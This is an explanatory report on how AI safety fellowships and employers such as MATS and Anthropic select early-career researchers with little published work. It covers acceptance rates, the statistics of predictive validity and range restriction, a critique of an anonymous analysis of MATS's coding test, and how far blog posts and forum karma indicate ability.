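# Selecting early-career AI alignment researchers who have little published work

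## What programmes look for when applicants have published little

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. Many newcomers enter the field through a fellowship, which pays them to spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Others start with a small grant for independent work or a junior post at a research organisation. Selectors must guess which applicants will later do good research, often with little evidence.

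In an established science, a department choosing a professor usually relies on the candidate's published record. It can read ten years of papers, see who has cited them and ask other specialists what they think. An alignment fellowship may be comparing an undergraduate, a physicist and a software engineer, none of whom has written a research paper. The programmes invite such people to apply. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists routes into the field for outsiders and notes that most of the programmes require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning.

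### Who selects, and what they decide

The best-documented selector is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a large AI safety research fellowship. For summer 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort until then. According to its August 2026 call for applications, MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships. OpenAI's runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists its priorities as research ability, technical judgment and capacity to execute. OpenAI requires letters of reference but no particular credentials.

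Within a fellowship, individual mentors do much of the selecting. MATS is divided into streams, each run by a mentor or group of mentors who choose their own fellows. These mentors look for different strengths, so an applicant whom one would rank near the top could be of no use to another. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, asks for a strong mathematical background. The mentor of a more philosophical stream describes fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so someone with almost none of one or the other would struggle. Arthur Conmy, who mentors work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), prioritises fast execution because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone speed from scratch.

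MATS points applicants to Manifund, the Foresight Institute and several other small funders that pay individuals to pursue independent projects or build skills. Their decision differs from a programme's because they may be funding someone who will have no mentor or office. They must therefore judge the plan and the person's ability to work alone.

Hiring teams commit to people for longer than fellowships do, and can spend more time testing them. *Our Hiring Process*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an application review with parts anonymised where possible, a coding interview, a technical interview, an interview of about an hour with the manager, and then a paid take-home task of 5 to 10 hours that staff grade without knowing who did it. Few fellowships with thousands of applicants could do this for everyone.

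### From form to offer at MATS

MATS is choosing the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027. Applications were open from 18 August to 6 September 2026. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, evaluation takes until early November and offers go out in the first half of that month.

Applicants start with a general form and apply to one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy and Governance. MATS estimated that the equivalent form for autumn 2026 would take one to two hours.

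Applicants who advance in a track can then apply to as many of its streams as they like, answering each stream's questions. MATS also sets standardised assessments for some tracks. Depending on the track and stream, applicants may have to take a coding test, complete a work test (a graded task that imitates the job) or submit a writing sample. Neel Nanda, whose stream works on interpretability, sets his own research task. If applicants do well enough, MATS contacts their references and sends them a form to fill in instead of asking for a letter. MATS forbids applicants to use language models anywhere in the application unless a test explicitly permits it.

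Interviews come last. The streams and applicants then rank each other, and a matching process uses both rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer.

The order makes sense because a form takes far less time to read than a senior researcher would spend with an applicant, so programmes have to use forms to narrow the field first. But this also means that a programme can reject an applicant with an unusual background on the form alone, before anyone who would have appreciated the rest of the evidence has seen it.

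MATS has changed how much of its selection it does centrally. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the 2024 round says that mentors interviewed candidates and sent MATS a ranked list, and that MATS invited people from the top down until the places ran out. The mentors seemed most interested in two research projects on the applicant's CV and asked little about software engineering. In 2025 mentors still judged candidates mainly on the applications to their own streams, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, and further tests differed between streams. By autumn 2026 MATS had added a central review before the streams' own evaluations.

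Some selection happens after the offer, once selectors have seen fellows do research, which an application cannot show. At MATS, fellows can apply to stay on for 6 to 12 months, and the programme decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of work from the first twelve weeks. About 80% of those who apply succeed (MATS, 2026).

### How few get in

MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants. Its leadership has given rates of 33% for summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% for summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who submitted a first-stage application. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%, which probably explains the range MATS advertises. The MATS selection analysis, an unsigned statistical report from May 2026 on a website that is not MATS's own, counts 126 offers to 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7%.

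A falling acceptance rate is weak evidence that fellows are getting better. The rate falls whenever more people apply for the same number of places, regardless of how good they are. The extra applicants to a famous programme will include some excellent people, but also some who only look excellent because they have learned what its selectors like to see.

### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic opened its Fellows Program in late 2024 as a pilot with 10 to 15 places, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals, though anyone could apply. Anthropic now reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each of whom spends four months on an empirical project with the company's researchers. In its current announcement, Anthropic tells applicants that they do not need a PhD, prior machine learning experience or published papers, and that it cares much more about the ability to execute on research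 than about credentials.

In its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic nevertheless required fluent Python, full-time availability and the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. It added that strong candidates might also have done empirical machine learning research or contributed to open-source software. Selection began with an application and reference check, followed by technical assessments and interviews, then a research discussion. Anthropic's criteria for the pilot had included "Research Potential", which applicants could show through earlier research experience, strong and fast programming, and clear communication.

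So a programme can drop papers as a requirement and still prefer people who have done research. MATS, similarly, welcomes applicants with no background in AI safety and gives little weight to education and seniority for its Empirical track, but it describes its strongest candidates as having a track record of research or relevant competence, and credible references. When a programme says papers are "not required", applicants without them can apply, but they can't infer their chances from that statement.

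Anthropic reports good outcomes for its fellows. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. In its posting for the 2026 summer cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. The difference doesn't show a decline, because the higher figures count papers produced rather than published, and offers received rather than accepted. Recent fellows may also have papers that aren't out yet.

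Neither set of figures is a good measure of how well Anthropic selects fellows. Fellows get close mentorship and about $15,000 a month for computing, and some rejected applicants might also have published with the same support. The hiring figure is also partly circular, because Anthropic both chose the fellows and decides which of them to hire.

### Signals, and how to check them

A *signal* is anything an evaluator can observe about an applicant and use to guess how good their later research will be. Besides publications, signals include blog posts and forum writing, replications of published papers, open-source code, answers to questions that ask for research ideas, scores on coding tests and work tests, degrees and olympiad medals, the employers and universities on a CV, earlier training programmes, references, and the impression a person makes in an interview. Evaluators may judge each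 of these informally or score it against a rubric. A small trial grant also produces a signal, but the funder has to pay for the grant to get it.

Testing whether a signal is useful requires comparing it with a later outcome, called the *criterion*. Common choices are mentors' ratings at the end of a fellowship, publications, and jobs in the field. The choice matters because people disagree about what makes a good fellow. One critic of MATS has argued that its recent fellows may be better at machine learning but often cannot explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS's leadership replied that more and more mentors care mainly about skill in carrying out research, and that many of them think strategic judgment can be learned on the job. The critic and the leadership would grade the same fellow differently, so a signal that predicts one grade might not predict the other.

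*Predictive validity* is the correlation between a signal at selection and performance measured later. It ranges from 0 for a worthless signal to 1 for a perfect one. A validity of 0.3 means that applicants who score one standard deviation above average on the signal will, on average, later perform 0.3 standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their mean.) A signal of this strength accounts for only 9% of the variance in later performance.

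Studies of selection also report the *AUC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unselected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Used in this way, the AUC measures how closely a signal agrees with the selectors' decisions, so a signal can have a high AUC and no predictive validity if the selectors are wrong.

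The last term is the *selection ratio*, the share of applicants a programme accepts. It determines how much a weak signal can improve the choice of applicants.

### Why a weak signal can still be worth using

Suppose a programme ranks its applicants by one signal and takes them from the top. Put both the signal and later performance on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the relation between the two is a straight line, then someone with a signal score of *x* has an expected performance of validity × *x*. Averaging over everyone selected gives

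expected gain = validity × mean standard score of those selected

where the gain is the average later performance of the people chosen, compared with choosing by lottery. If scores follow the normal bell curve, the mean depends only on the selection ratio. At 5% it is about 2.06, so a validity of 0.3 gives a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average person selected would then perform better than roughly 73% of the applicant pool.

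| Share selected | Mean standard score of those selected | Gain at validity 0.3 | Gain at validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 33% | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

The 33% and 5% rows are close to MATS's acceptance rates in 2022 and now. A signal with a validity of 0.3 would be worth nearly twice as much to the programme now as in 2022, even though its accuracy is the same. The top row is close to MATS's decision about extensions. Twelve weeks of observed research ought to be a far better signal than an application form, but it can improve selection only a little when four in five applicants succeed.

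A selection method can raise average performance and still miss most of the strongest applicants. If 2,000 people apply for 100 places and the validity is again 0.3, then under the same assumptions about 14 of the 100 people chosen would be among the 100 who would have performed best. A lottery would find about 5. A programme can reasonably be pleased with nearly tripling that number, but it would still reject about 86 of the 100 strongest applicants, so those it rejects can conclude that their rejection is weak evidence of how well they would have performed.

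The formula somewhat overstates the gain for real programmes. It assumes that everyone accepts their offer and that selection follows a single ranking, whereas MATS has dozens of streams with different criteria. It also treats every applicant as a serious competitor. If half the applicants never had a chance, they make the selection ratio smaller, and part of the calculated gain comes from rejecting people whom any method would have rejected.

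The source of the 0.3 correlation is a harder problem, because a programme can observe later performance under its own mentors only for the people it admitted. A correlation measured among people already selected is smaller than it would be across all applicants, an effect known as range restriction.

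## How a signal's predictive power is measured, and why the figures mislead

MATS has the records it would need to check its own selection, including thousands of scored applications and mentors' ratings of several hundred fellows. The most detailed public attempt to connect the scores with the ratings is the MATS selection analysis, a set of 31 short statistical studies of the cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2026. Its most striking advice is to drop MATS's coding test or give it less weight, because in three cohorts the scores predicted who got in but not who did well. However, selection can itself change a correlation, which affects how far these results support that advice.

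### Where the analysis comes from

The analysis has no named author, and MATS does not appear to have commented on it publicly. Someone with access to MATS's records probably wrote it, because it contains details that an outsider would struggle to know, such as a fault in the summer 2026 application form that swapped two panels of questions. That access doesn't show that MATS endorses the analysis's recommendations.

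There are signs that an AI model did some of the work, including a note about saving a data problem to "project memory". In places the commentary contradicts the tables. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, one of the 31 studies, states in its commentary that alumni credit MATS with giving them connections more often than with improving their skills, but in its table 32 alumni name skills and 24 name connections. Another study describes selection in summer 2025 as fully decentralised, while three others use centralised review scores from that round. The tables seem more trustworthy than the commentary, and they contain enough data to redo much of the arithmetic.

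### The coding-test result

CodeSignal is a commercial programming test, and MATS used the same version of it for three cohorts. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether MATS admitted them and, for those who became fellows, with the average of their mentors' ratings for domain skill, research execution, alignment with the programme's mission and knowledge of AI safety.

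| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

An admitted applicant had a 70–78% chance of outscoring a rejected one, which is unsurprising because MATS used the scores in its selection. But among the fellows, higher scorers got slightly lower ratings in two cohorts, and scores and ratings were almost unrelated in the third.

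The author gave anyone caught cheating a score of zero, which raises the AUC if MATS rejected them. The correlations leave out 77 of the 275 rated fellows because they had no test score.

### How selection hides a good signal

Suppose a coding test has a validity of 0.4 across all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% on that test alone. Every fellow now has a high score. The differences between their scores are small, so everything else that affects performance tends to drown them out. If scores and performance follow bell curves, then

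correlation among those selected = v × u / √(1 − v² + v²u²)

where *v* is the validity among all applicants and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those selected, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. For the top 5%, *u* is about 0.37. The correlation falls to 0.4 × 0.37 / √(0.84 + 0.16 × 0.14), or about 0.16.

This is direct range restriction, because the programme selects on the signal itself. Range restriction is indirect when the programme selects on another variable, usually one related to the signal or to later performance, as *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains. Most real selection is indirect, according to *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, a study of admission to British medical schools.

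Indirect selection can hide even more. Suppose the programme adds the coding score to a second signal, say a rating of research experience, which also has a validity of 0.4 and is unrelated to the coding score among applicants. It then takes the top 5% on the total:

- The total keeps only 14% of its variance among those selected, but the difference between the two scores varies as much as before. The coding score therefore keeps (0.14 + 1) / 2, or 57%, of its variance.
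- The covariance between coding score and performance falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.055.
- The variance of performance falls from 1 to 0.72.
- The correlation is therefore 0.055 / √(0.57 × 0.72), or about 0.09.

The coding test looks useless when it is judged only on the fellows who were selected. A fellow with a mediocre coding score must have had excellent research experience to get in, so weak coders perform almost as well as strong ones. The two signals were unrelated among applicants, but among those selected they have a correlation of about −0.76. Statisticians call this collider bias.

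University departments have had a similar argument about the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Miller and colleagues had concluded that GRE scores don't help predict which physics students will complete a PhD. In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, Weissman (2019) objected that range restriction and a bias similar to collider bias had distorted the analysis. He also accused Miller and colleagues of blurring the difference between failing to find an effect and showing that there is none.

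That difference matters a lot in small samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about (2.8 / *r*)² + 3 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 takes about 300 fellows, and detecting one of 0.09 takes about 1,000. MATS has roughly 70 fellows per cohort with both a score and a rating, so it would need about 14 cohorts to detect the smaller correlation.

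### How far the results count against the test

None of the three cohorts is conclusive on its own. Pooled and weighted by size, they give a correlation of −0.09 across 198 fellows, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to +0.06. That interval narrowly excludes the 0.09 of the worked example, so a test with a validity of 0.4, combined with one equally good signal, probably wouldn't have produced these results.

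A test that helps predict later performance can still correlate negatively with it among the people selected, if they were chosen using both the test and a better signal. If a coding test had a validity of 0.3 and the other signal 0.5, for example, the test's correlation with performance among those selected would be about −0.07. A programme could look at that figure and drop a test that was helping it choose.

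However, the admission AUCs limit how much of the test's poor performance range restriction can explain. In the worked example with two equal signals, the coding test would have predicted admission with an AUC of about 0.90. The real AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.78, so MATS must have relied on the test less than the example assumes, and the fellows' scores must have varied more.

A rough model can account for this. About 11% of the applicants with scores got in, and the AUCs are consistent with a correlation of about 0.4 between the test and MATS's overall judgment of each applicant. If that judgment has a validity of 0.5, a coding test with a validity of 0.4 should still correlate at about 0.27 with ratings among fellows, which a sample of 198 would very probably detect. Under the same assumption about MATS's judgment, working backwards from the pooled result gives the test a validity of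 about 0.1 across all applicants, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.2. If MATS's judgment instead had a validity of 0.7, the estimate for the test would rise to nearly 0.2 and the top of the range to nearly 0.3.

The results are fairly good evidence that the test doesn't strongly predict mentors' ratings, but they don't show whether it predicts them weakly or not at all.

The separate ratings are more informative than their average. The coding test's correlations with mission alignment were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, which pool to about −0.25. All three are negative, and chance would rarely produce a pooled figure so far from zero, although the analysis dismisses the correlations with individual ratings as small and inconsistent. The negative correlation more likely arose because MATS accepted weaker coders when they seemed unusually committed than because learning to program makes people care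 less about AI safety. The pooled correlations with domain skill and research execution, which a coding test might reasonably predict, are only −0.03 and −0.07.

Some evidence from summer 2026 is more favorable to the CodeSignal test, although MATS used a different version that year. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream with its own five-hour take-home engineering task. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.15 between CodeSignal scores and results on that task among 87 applicants, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.36. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation among all applicants is probably higher.

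MATS also let 14 applicants through to the streams' own review because of their CodeSignal results, although their overall scores were too low. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that five of them were each ranked by at least one stream, while none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced normally were ranked. But a stream's ranking is another selection decision, and doesn't show that those five would do good research.

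MATS could reasonably stop using the test to choose between strong applicants. But the data don't show that programming ability is unimportant, because they cover only people MATS considered good enough to admit.

### Predicting ratings from the whole application

An application as a whole might be predictive even if a single test is not. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fits a separate regression for each cohort, using the applicant's CodeSignal score, level of education and three counts of the skills on their CV. For the later two cohorts, the regressions also include reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

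The result is an R², the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that the features account for. A regression always fits some of the variation in its sample, even if the features are random numbers. With *k* random features and *n* fellows, the expected R² is *k* / (*n* − 1). Adjusted R² corrects for this.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features | R² | R² expected by chance | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
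| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The commentary describes all three as under 25%, which is wrong for two of them. But chance could explain all of the first result and more than half of the third. Only the summer 2025 result is clearly better than chance.

The reviewers' four scores look more promising by themselves. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports an R² for them of 0.16 among 86 fellows from summer 2025 and 0.18 among 59 from winter 2026. Adjustment lowers both to about 0.12, equivalent to a single signal with a correlation of 0.35. That is quite respectable among people who have already been selected, and the correlation could well be higher across all applicants. The skill counts that a language model extracted from CVs predicted about as well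 as random numbers.

This makes the analysis seem too pessimistic in describing fine distinctions between top applicants as largely guesswork. But if selection in summer 2025 was decentralised, it is unclear when reviewers produced that round's central scores. If they scored applications after the fellowship had started, they might already have known how some fellows were doing.

### What a mentor's rating measures

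Every correlation so far treats the mentor's rating as an accurate measure of the fellow, which it may not be. Mentors give four ratings, but these mostly rise and fall together. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in each cohort, compared with the 25% expected if the four ratings were unrelated. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed with a fellow raises all four ratings. But good researchers may really be better at all four things, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

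Mentors also seem to be distinguishing something besides general quality. A second factor accounts for another 21–23% of the variation according to the table, although the commentary puts it at 10–15%. Given the coding results, this factor could be the difference between technical skill and commitment to the mission, which is roughly what MATS's leadership and its critic disagreed about.

A second mentor might also rate the same fellow differently. The *reliability* of a rating is the correlation between two independent ratings of the same person, and it limits what any signal can achieve:

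observed correlation = correlation with true performance × √reliability

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a signal that correlates 0.4 with true performance would correlate only 0.28 with the ratings. More than one evaluator rated some MATS fellows, so MATS could estimate the reliability, but the analysis just averages those ratings.

Reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme, and this grade is the closest thing to a second opinion on the fellow. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 between these grades and mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The grades don't predict publications either. Some disagreement is to be expected, because a fellow can plan well and execute poorly, and the latest grading scheme may give weight to things that mentors don't. But the two assessments cover the same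 people over the same few months and barely agree, so no application form can predict both well.

Ratings are also a poor way to tell whether selection is improving. MATS's leadership has said that they have risen consistently. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The leadership said this before the winter 2026 programme, and the first three averages don't rise steadily, though the leadership may also have had earlier cohorts in mind. The analysis describes the ratings as "remarkably stable", which understates the rise in the last cohort, when 40% of fellows were rated 8 or higher, compared with 22%, 33% and 25% in the previous three.

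Mentors' average rating of fellows has changed less than one might expect, given that admission has become much harder since 2022. Mentors probably compare fellows with other recent fellows, in which case the average could stay near 7 however good the fellows become. The ratings also have little room to rise. In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how enthusiastic they were about their fellows continuing their research, and for 94% of fellows the answer was at least 7 out of 10.

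### Publications as the outcome

Publications at least don't depend on what a mentor thinks of a fellow's personality. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* recommends that MATS keep scoring applicants' publication records, which it calls the most consistent signal across cohorts. The evidence for this is thin, because although publication record contributes most to the prediction in summer 2025 and winter 2026, reviewers didn't score it in any earlier cohort. In the summer 2025 sample, 10 of 21 fellows had published, and in the winter 2026 sample, 13 of 87 had.

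The models' predictions may be no better than chance. The AUCs for the four cohorts from summer 2024 onwards are 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75, but the author tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it. An ordinary regression with the same number of random features would typically produce AUCs of about 0.70, 0.77, 0.9 and 0.75 in groups of these sizes. These chance figures would be lower if the author used a method that discourages overfitting, but the only way to be sure is to test each model on fellows who weren't used to fit it.

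The regressions also left out 154 fellows from the first three cohorts who had stayed on for the extension, because the analysis assigns each fellow to the last phase they attended and counts the extension as a separate phase. Among fellows whose last phase was the summer 2024 extension, 31 of 33 had published, compared with 26 of 42 who stopped after the main programme. Because the regressions exclude most of the successful fellows, they are weak evidence of what predicts success.

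People who have published before are probably more likely to publish again. But the data don't establish that a publication record is the most consistent predictor of later research, and such a record doesn't help in choosing between applicants who have all published nothing.

### The programme changes the outcome

Publications also depend on the project and the mentor. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 46% replied. Of these, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Alumni can't be sure of this, and those who had a good experience may have been more likely to reply. But if their answers are even roughly right, a fellow's publication record reflects the programme's help as well as the fellow's own ability.

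A worthless signal can look good if the fellows who have it get better support. Suppose applicants from famous universities tend to get the mentors with the most time and the most publishable projects. They will then publish more, even if they are no better at research. Attending a famous university would then predict publications among fellows, and a programme that relied on it would conclude that it was choosing well.

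It is also hard to know how the rejected applicants would have done. Medical schools have the same problem and have developed corrections for it. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) compares four of them, first on simulated data and then on real data from one school. Two are formulas similar to the one above, run in reverse. The other two estimate the missing outcomes statistically from how the observed variables relate to each other.

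Such corrections work best when the school selects by known rules and admits a fairly large share of applicants. Even *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* had outcomes for only 22.7% of applicants. For MATS's coding test, the figure is 8.5% (198 of 2,317). MATS mentors also choose partly on interview impressions that may not be in any dataset. MATS could use the corrections to get a rough range, as in the model of the coding test, but shouldn't rely much on a precise figure.

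### Studies that would give better answers

A simple improvement would be to follow up the applicants MATS rejected. Their papers and jobs are often public, and MATS already has their scores. A recent audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found that none had published results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Applicants supplied their data for a selection decision, so a programme would need their consent, or another legal basis, to use it for research. It could easily ask for consent on the next application form. Rejected applicants have no rating from a MATS mentor, so the study would need a criterion that applies to everyone, such as an expert panel's assessment of their best work two years later.

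If a programme had outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants, it could compare those just above and just below its cutoff. On a graph of later performance against application score, the slope on each side of the cutoff shows how well the score predicts performance. Any jump at the cutoff is the effect of the programme, because people a point apart should otherwise be very similar. This design, called regression discontinuity, requires a cutoff but no change to how the programme admits people. In summer 2026, MATS used a cutoff to decide which applicants reached the streams' own review, but final offers depend on many separate rankings by mentors.

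Admitting some applicants at random would give clearer results. A programme could accept its obvious choices, reject those who clearly fall short, and fill the remaining places by lottery from a borderline group. Only chance would then determine which borderline applicants got in. Detecting a programme effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 applicants who won the lottery and 175 who lost. If MATS drew lots for 40 places among 80 borderline applicants, it would need four or five cohorts. It would learn less about the score used to define the borderline group, since everyone in that group has a similar one.

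MATS's leadership has objected to randomising admissions. Its mentors are volunteers, good mentors are scarcer than good fellows, and many mentors would refuse to work with someone they hadn't chosen. The most important outcomes also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which seems a long time to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. These are reasonable objections to assigning fellows to mentors at random, but they are much weaker if a mentor first names four people they would be equally happy to take and two of them are then drawn at random. The objections don't apply to following up rejected applicants.

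A programme could evaluate a signal by collecting it without using it to select people. For example, MATS could give every applicant a coding test and hide the results from reviewers and mentors until the fellowship is over. Nobody would get in because of their score, though some range restriction would remain because good coders also tend to have better CVs. *Admission testing for higher education* comes close to the ideal, since the admission committee rejected none of the applicants. Its results still needed correcting for range restriction, because some applicants chose not to enrol and some students dropped out.

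Most fellowships are too small to do any of this alone. A programme with 15 places a round would take decades to reach 1,000 fellows, while ten programmes the size of MATS could together reach that number in one round. The programmes would have to use the same tests and agree on how to measure success before anyone saw the results. They would also have to analyse each programme's data separately before combining the results. Otherwise, a programme with stronger applicants and better mentors could create a correlation between scores and outcomes in the pooled data that doesn't exist within any of the programmes.

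## Blog posts and forum writing as evidence of ability

Many applicants who have never published a paper have written about AI alignment online. Some have a personal blog. Others post on LessWrong, a discussion site that anyone can join, or on the Alignment Forum, its smaller sister site for technical work. Readers of both sites vote on posts, which gives each post a score called karma. Because this writing is public, a selector can read it without asking the applicant for anything, and unlike a CV, it can show how the applicant reasons.

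### What selectors say they want

MATS lists blog posts, publications and open-source projects as ways for applicants to show that they learn quickly and can do strong research. It also recommends posting as a way to "cultivate strong references". So a post can help an applicant even if no selector reads it, because an established researcher who likes it may later vouch for them.

On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic similarly tells candidates for technical jobs to put interesting independent research, "a thoughtful blog post" or contributions to open source at the top of their résumé. In a July 2025 version, *Join the team*, it gave nearly the same advice under the heading "We value direct evidence of ability". This advice covers technical jobs in general, so it doesn't show how much weight the safety teams give to a post. In an advertisement for an interpretability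 job, Anthropic asks for people who like writing up their results "even when they're null", meaning the experiment found no effect.

The hiring announcement for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team doesn't mention blog posts. The team screens CVs and strongly encourages applicants to add a note, with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to work there. It warns that a CV alone rarely shows whether someone cares about extreme risks from AI, and asks people without relevant jobs to explain why they want to change direction. The two-paragraph note could cover both points in much less time than a blog post.

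None of these organisations says how often a post changes a decision, which probably depends on whether anyone opens the link. According to the MATS selection analysis, a language model graded applicants' materials against rubrics in summer 2026 before the streams reviewed them. If a grader sees only a post's title on a CV, the applicant gets credit for posting, regardless of the post's quality.

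### What a reader can infer from a post

Among blog and forum posts, a write-up of an experiment or a proof most resembles a small paper. The reader can check whether the author compared a new method with a simple alternative, showed randomly chosen examples as well as flattering ones, and stated what the results leave open. One MATS mentor thinks well of people who publish careful negative results and poorly of people who oversell positive ones. A finished write-up also shows that the author can complete a project, which is hard to learn from an interview.

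A first blog post is relatively weak evidence that the author can choose a good question. One mentor advises beginners to start with well-defined projects, such as extending a published paper, because learning to generate good ideas takes much longer. An applicant who sensibly follows this advice will write a first post whose question came mostly from someone else. The reader also can't see how much help the author had, or how many other projects they abandoned.

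A conceptual post argues for a claim without testing it, for instance that a safety technique will stop working once models can recognise when they are being tested. Its writer is more likely to have chosen the question. The reader can see whether they define their terms and answer the strongest objection or only a weak one. But there is no result to check. A fluent writer can make a bad argument persuasive, and a selector who already agrees with the conclusion will probably judge the reasoning too kindly. The post also gives almost no evidence of whether its writer can run an experiment.

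The comments under a conceptual post can be more informative than the post itself, because the author has to answer criticism they may not have prepared for. Someone who concedes a good point and corrects the argument has shown a habit that is hard to see in a CV or a polished paper.

A summary of someone else's work shows whether the writer understood it. A selector who knows the original can spot mistakes quickly, so summaries are the easiest posts to grade. However, a summary requires no new ideas, and many people who explain research well never produce any. Language models can also now write competent summaries of most papers.

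A reader can judge from a single post whether the author's confidence fits the evidence in it, but not whether the author is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Suppose only 60% of an author's 80% claims come true. A reader would need about 36 such claims with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence at the usual 5% significance level.

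Careful reasoning is easy to confuse with style. LessWrong writers often attach probabilities to their claims and open with a note on how sure they are. Long-time readers pick up this custom, but following it doesn't make them better at estimating probabilities. A newcomer to the site, or someone writing in a second language, may reason just as carefully but seem less thoughtful. Selectors can reduce this bias by grading specific things, such as whether the evidence supports the main claim, instead of relying on their general impression of the author.

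### Karma as a shortcut

Checking a post's karma is faster than reading it, and some funders already treat votes as evidence of quality. In a comment on *Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal to fund alignment researchers, one funder described a $12,000 grant that supported a mathematician with a PhD for about a year of study. The mathematician later found "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models behave strangely. As evidence that the grant succeeded, the funder noted that this was for a while the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum. Glitch tokens were a real discovery, but they were also bizarre and funny, which attracts votes too.

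Karma depends on a lot besides quality. A post gets more readers if the writer is well known, or if it discusses a model released that week rather than a month earlier. People vote for conclusions they agree with. Few readers can judge a difficult mathematical post, so it may get few votes however good it is. LessWrong also gives more weight to votes from users with high karma, which may filter out some poor judgment but makes the score depend more on the tastes of established users.

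Selecting applicants on their posts' karma instead of an expert's grades could halve the gain from selection. Suppose the quality of a post, as graded by a careful expert, correlates at 0.4 with the author's later research, and karma correlates at 0.5 with quality. If the other causes of karma are unrelated to research ability, karma correlates with later research at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. A programme that accepts 5% of applicants would then gain about 0.4 standard deviations by selecting on karma, compared with 0.8 by selecting on the expert's grades. These correlations are guesses, but any imperfect proxy for quality loses some validity in this way.

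One former MATS fellow attended two cohorts and guessed that quality had slipped slightly between them. The fellow suggested that MATS should measure something besides academic record, coding and machine learning experience, perhaps something like LessWrong karma but harder to game. Such a measure would be difficult to design, because once karma counts towards admission, applicants have a reason to pick popular topics and ask their friends for votes.

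LessWrong's annual review might be an improvement. Users look back at posts at least a year old, and the site features the fifty or so that have lasted best. A post that was merely topical should do worse in the review than in its first week. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey wanted to avoid producing results that get some upvotes and are then forgotten. But the voters are still LessWrong users, and someone who starts writing in spring can't wait over a year for the review before applying to a fellowship that autumn.

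### People found through their posts

Blog posts do bring some researchers opportunities. One researcher, who later ran hiring at an AI safety organisation, reports that several people and organisations had approached him about a job or project and almost always mentioned one of his posts. He was also doing a PhD in machine learning and had been through MATS, so the posts may have got him noticed without being the main reason people trusted him.

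Cases like this become known because the person succeeded. If ten beginners get jobs through their posts, we can't tell from their stories whether 20 people were posting or 2,000. Measuring how well posts predict success requires choosing cases before their outcomes are known.

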